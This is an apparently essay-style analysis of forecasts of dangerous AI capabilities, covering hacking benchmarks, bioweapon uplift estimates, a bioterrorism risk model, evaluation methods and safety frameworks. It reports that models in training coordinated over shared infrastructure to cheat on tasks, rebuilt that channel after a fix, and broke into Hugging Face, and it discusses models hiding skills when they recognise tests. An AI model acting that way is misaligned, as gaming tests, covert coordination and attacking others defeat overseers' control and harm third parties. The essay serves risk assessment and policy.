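Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, so a forecaster extending that trend would have expected its score in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers at first saw no difference between the two models because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

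The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. By Epoch AI's count, 21 large organizations disclosed 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. In June they disclosed about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organizations were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws is fewer false alarms, since a model that can write an exploit can prove that a flaw is real.

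The clearest jump was in completing whole attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on single challenges and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. A moderate gain in reliability at each step would produce this pattern, because the gains multiply over a long attack.

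Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits the earlier trend once one accounts for its larger size. He regards developers' regained ability to make models bigger as the real break. If he is right, a forecaster needed to predict when larger models would become practical, which a chart of hacking scores would not have shown.

Forecasts of Mythos's effects went further than the tests could support. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, calling the model "a real technical advance" but saying that the public response went beyond what anyone knew about its use in the field. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that results depended heavily on how well people directed the models and checked their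 output. Skilled attackers can do this too, so the requirement limits novices more than experts.

### Biological weapons

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused biological disaster, meaning more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems with laboratory procedures. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, went from 0.38 to 0.7 per cent.

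The experts thought this test result was years away, but OpenAI's o3 model had reportedly reached it already. It answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own fields. Taken literally, the biologists' answers meant that the risk had just risen fivefold. But they expected the result years later and may have assumed other changes by then, so their estimate may not apply to 2025.

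AI companies define two thresholds for this danger. At the lower one, a model can substantially help people with basic scientific training make a known weapon. At the higher one, it can substantially help experts develop a new threat. *AI 2027* forecast that a model in late 2025 could give terrorists substantial help. A more detailed forecast, written soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, gave median dates of late 2025 for the lower threshold and late 2026 for the higher one.

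The companies' statements do not settle whether the first date was right. In April 2025, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In May, Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out this level of risk for Claude Opus 4. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. The forecast was a few months late if taking precautions counts as crossing the threshold, but nobody can score it if crossing requires proof.

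Experiments have not removed the doubt. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Anthropic measured it by having volunteers plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those who did not. The company had set its limit at five times, but the group without the model scored 25 per cent, so reaching the limit would have required a score of 125 per cent, which was impossible unless the scale went above 100.

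For the higher threshold, the forecast from August 2025 or soon after used METR's time horizon as a substitute for a biological test. The forecast was for a horizon of eight hours by about April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed that in February. But a horizon for software tasks is poor evidence about laboratory work, and METR expects horizons to differ enormously between fields.

### Where the errors came from

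Most of the errors about test scores came from a change in how developers trained models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of trend on four measures. Progress had sped up on three of them: the combined index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others.

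Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. This suggests that tools account for some of the recent gains, although Epoch AI notes that it had only about a year of earlier data for this test. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model, so its horizons include improvements in tools and don't measure how much of the gain came from the model alone.

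| Forecast | Result | Most likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every seven months (March 2025) | 6 hours predicted for November 2026, 27 measured | Reasoning models changed the trend, perhaps helped by tools |
| Epoch AI's trend (December 2025) | Within one point in June 2026 | No large error for public models |
| Arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 | At most six months early | Bigger training runs brought no sudden jump |
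| Trend in hacking tests | Mythos Preview arrived about seven months early | Probably the return to larger models |
| Experts on the virology test | Years too late | Underestimated the models |
| Time horizons applied to company research | At least 33 times too long | Mostly the difference between test tasks and real work |
| Help for novices with biological weapons by late 2025 | Nobody can score it | No agreed way to tell when a model crosses the threshold |

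## Ways to anticipate dangerous AI combinations

A forecast that a model will pass a virology test is not enough to predict whether a terrorist could start an epidemic with it. That depends on the terrorist's other resources, the tools people connect to the model, and how much the combined system helps a non-expert. Researchers study these questions by working backwards from a harm to the steps needed to cause it, testing complete systems, and running trials with people.

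### Working backwards from a harm

An analyst who plans backwards picks one harm and one kind of attacker, lists everything the attacker would need, and crosses off what the attacker already has. The remaining items are the parts to watch. If someone had done this in 1996 for extortion by encryption, the list would have included a payment channel that police could not easily trace.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, uses ladders and gates to describe the method. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height shows how hard it is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The rungs of an actor's ladder are expertise, money, materials, staff and access, and AI can add missing ones. A model that explains uranium enrichment barely helps a novice, who has no centrifuges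 or uranium, but it may help a state that already has nuclear engineers and civilian reactors. The same model can therefore make a harm feasible years sooner for one actor without changing the date for another.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses similar reasoning to decide when developers should add costly safeguards. He lists six AI capabilities as candidate "tripwires": helping novices with chemical or biological weapons, giving states similar help, making professional persuasion much cheaper, strengthening state hacking, speeding up the discovery or use of software flaws, and automating AI research. He looks for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, even after defenders respond. Fraud might not qualify, because early losses could push banks to improve detection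 before the damage grew very large.

Planning backwards gives a list of conditions but no date. Like a component forecast, it fails if the analyst leaves out a substitute for one of the missing parts.

### From a skill to a probability

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance institute GovAI, turns the list into a probability. It covers attacks by one person or a group of up to five, and counts an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths. The yearly chance of one is roughly

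A × L × O × R × E

A is the number of people with enough money to try, L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles such as the police. R is the chance that such a person tries in a given year. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20 per cent.

In the main scenario, AI raises L by 10 percentage points for science graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) and helps them write an attack plan that security experts would rate as satisfactory. The table multiplies Righetti's central estimates, with the figure before AI first in each pair.

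| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would overcome other obstacles (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to do both | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
| Would try in a year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
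| Expected attacks a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.0003 → 0.010 |

The last row adds up to one attack every 130 years or so without AI and every 18 years or so with it. One attack in five causes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.1 per cent. When Righetti draws each number from a range instead of using only the central value, the chance rises from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent.

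The PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the table, but about three-quarters of the expected attacks without AI come from them. With AI their share falls to about a fifth, so a government that watched only specialists would miss most of the risk.

R is the number with the least evidence behind it. Righetti found about two people in 30 years of public cases who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. Other comparisons, such as attempts to kill American presidents, suggest a higher rate, and the 90 per cent range for each group spans a factor of 100. No data support the assumption that R doubles for people without a PhD once AI makes the task easier. If R stayed the same, the result would be 0.7 per cent a year instead of 1.1. If R rose tenfold for those two groups, it would be 4.7 per cent.

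Skill and intent also multiply each other's effects. When Righetti raises the science graduates' laboratory success to 10 per cent and changes nothing else, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. Raising only their intent, to one person per million, gives fewer than 33,000. Raising both gives more than 100,000.

Six specialists and five forecasters with excellent records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year. Their review is a weaker check on the model than it appears, because they had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and may have stayed close to it. Some of their individual ranges did not overlap.

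The model estimates how much the risk would rise if AI reached a certain skill level, but not when AI will reach it. It is mainly useful for identifying which facts would change that estimate. Governments may know more about R than the public does, and trials can measure L.

### Testing complete systems

A system test connects a real model to tools, accounts and a network, and measures what they achieve together. Its result is more reliable than one obtained by multiplying five estimates. But tests have to be safe, and CSIS notes that they cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises.

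The timing of a test matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which began much earlier in development. A timeline that CSIS cites supports this. Weeks before the attack, models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI noticed after an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, agents had rebuilt the channel they used to coordinate, and they later used it in the attack. Apollo, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in the proposal because it is becoming such an evaluator, but the timeline is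 good evidence for its argument.

People will build better tools after the test, so testers need a safety margin that triggers the alarm well before the model reaches the dangerous level. The gains that Davidson and colleagues reviewed give a rough starting point for setting its size. Most single techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, so a margin that covers one of them must be more than fivefold. If the gains multiply, covering two requires a margin of more than 25-fold.

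Adding a margin of a few points to the final score can also be misleading. In the earlier example of a 50-step task, cutting the error rate at each step by three-quarters raises success from 8 to 53 per cent. Testers should instead record how often each step fails and recalculate the result with fewer errors.

Tests that are easier to run provide another kind of margin. Karnofsky suggests first describing a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For a weapon, this might mean having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. Testers can then design easier tests of skills that the limit eval requires. A model that fails these would almost certainly fail the limit eval. The margin disappears once models pass the easier tests, which is why the virology test on which OpenAI's o3 beat the experts now provides much less reassurance.

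A margin for tools doesn't help if the model performs worse on purpose, because a score of zero multiplied by a margin of 25 is still zero. Some models show signs of recognizing that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and Apollo lists it among the main limits of testing. A model that recognizes a test might hide a skill or behave better than it would in normal use. Developers can look for this by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work, but only after people have started using the model.

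### Trials with people

An uplift trial measures how much AI helps people do a task. Researchers give the same task to two similar groups, one with AI and one with ordinary tools such as the Internet, and compare the results. These trials provide the most direct evidence for L in Righetti's model.

CSIS describes two virology trials that seem to disagree. In one, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the Internet. The increase in the probability of success depends on how often the Internet group succeeded. If 10 per cent of that group succeeded, about 34 per cent would succeed with AI. If 1 per cent succeeded, about 4.5 per cent would succeed with AI.

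In the other trial, 153 people did the laboratory work, and those with AI models from mid-2025 were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series of steps. Both results can be right, because AI supplied written knowledge but people still needed practical skill.

The second result rules out a very large gain from AI but not the dangerous one that Righetti worries about, because the trial was small for such a rare success. Suppose half of the participants had AI. If it raised success from 1 to 11 per cent, the gain in Righetti's scenario, a trial of that size would detect the difference only about seven times in ten. If it raised success from 5 to 15 per cent, the trial would detect the difference about half the time.

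Trials also need to be long. Righetti's survey of experts and forecasters implies that, at present, about 63 per cent of the successes among science graduates would come from people who kept trying for a year or more. Most would-be attackers would give up long before that. AI would therefore matter most if it helped novices within three to six months, and a trial must last about that long to detect such help. By the time researchers publish the results, developers have released several newer models. Long trials are therefore better for checking whether cheaper tests predict real performance than for deciding whether to release a particular model.

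### When the tools change and the model does not

All three methods describe a system at one moment, so it matters when they are repeated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework with rules for when to repeat them. The European Union has a code of practice that AI developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlined principles for American legislation in November, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports the details.

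| Rule or proposal | When a new assessment is due | Would a new tool alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | New frontier model, or a significant change in how people can use an existing one | Yes, if significant |
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation | Only when the six months are up |
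| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | Sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | No |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Material change in capabilities, for example through access to more tools | Yes, if material |
| Amodei's proposals, November 2026 | Start of training or internal use of a new frontier model | No |

Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. The companies revise their frameworks often, so the first three rows show how a trigger can work but may not match current rules. Most single techniques in Davidson and colleagues' review gave gains larger than Anthropic's fourfold trigger, which suggests that a few good tools can change a model as much as the training increase the policy was written to catch.

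Amodei's proposals would partly cover new tools in another way, by placing evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" inside every frontier company, where they could notice that an old model had gained new permissions. He also wants government agencies, or organizations they license, to test every frontier model, and he wants the government to be able to block a release or an internal use.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, also focuses on the model. It suggests that a company should test each new version for a fixed period, at first ten days and later perhaps 90, before using it for other work. The testing period would start when the company files a fingerprint of the model's exact weights, the numbers set in training. The post notes that problems with agent teams, long tasks and memory are harder to find in short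 tests. But a company could add memory or a team of agents to an approved model without changing its weights, so the testing period would not restart.

Popular scaffolds change too often for developers to retest everything each time. CSIS recommends new tests after "material changes in model performance", but nobody can detect such a change without testing. A more practical rule would require quick automatic tests on every update and a full assessment when a system gains a new kind of access, such as to payments, laboratory equipment or an open network. This would still leave a gap, because these rules apply to developers, while customers or strangers often connect the tools.

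Lawmakers have little to copy so far. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal rules and found that it set out the plan to override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods and thresholds on which the rest of the proposal depends. Anthropic (2026) called the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young" in its own proposal that month.

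### Harms that nobody listed

Planning backwards can find only the harms that somebody thought to plan for. Karnofsky writes that, to his knowledge, all major efforts to define dangerous capabilities fall into four areas: chemical and biological weapons, hacking, persuasion, and AI that acts on its own. He mostly considered skills that some people already have, and left out tasks that depend on physical presence or personal relationships. These limits were sensible ways to keep the list short, but they mean the method can miss harms that fall outside them.

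None of Karnofsky's six tripwires describes the break-in at Hugging Face, where models attacked another company to cheat on a test. But one of the six is the skill that made the break-in possible, finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. A list of capabilities can therefore be useful even when the predicted scenarios are wrong, because the same capability can be used in many scenarios.

Wide use may reveal further combinations. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to build the next one, but wants the public to have the model during that time. Many more people would then try it with many more tools. Some would be attackers, so public access suits harms that defenders can repair quickly, such as software faults, much better than epidemics.

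Another answer is to spend more on defences that work whatever the combination turns out to be. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component today" among the defences against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want society to rely on every developer building a safe model and keeping it from the wrong people. They are founding an organization to study resilience, which gives them a reason to stress its neglect, but their argument does not depend on the claim that it is neglected.

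The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the defences that Anthropic recommended in June. The defences against biological threats include screening by companies that make DNA to order, early warning systems and protective equipment. Those against hacking include securing old and open-source software. Early warning would help against a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or an attack, without anyone having to predict which will come.

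Few defences are completely general, though. Backups, for example, do nothing against ransomware gangs that only steal data. Planning backwards is still useful because a society has to choose which general defences to buy first, and that choice requires some view of the likely harms. A defence that blocks several listed pathways is also more likely to block one that nobody listed.

### The cost and speed of resilience

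The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit arm, has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). Righetti's model allows a rough check of whether that sum is reasonable. In the main scenario, the added risk amounts to about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion. Over ten years, the $25 billion would pay for itself if it removed 2.5 per cent of that added risk, or 25 per cent if the true risk were a tenth as large. This calculation covers only one threat and leaves out other benefits, such as fewer deaths from ordinary epidemics, but it also assumes that AI reaches the skill level in the scenario.

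Some defences take a long time to build even when there is money for them. In the United States, an update to the government's framework for screening DNA orders was due in August 2025, and CSIS found it still unfinished a year later. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. Defences can take a decade to build, as those against drones do, while a user can connect a model to a new tool in minutes.

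Where defences are too slow, the remaining options are to keep the last missing part out of reach or to slow AI progress. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing the growth of AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Stanton reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. How much a delay helps depends on the defence, since two months is enough to install a software update but far too short to build a national stock of protective equipment.
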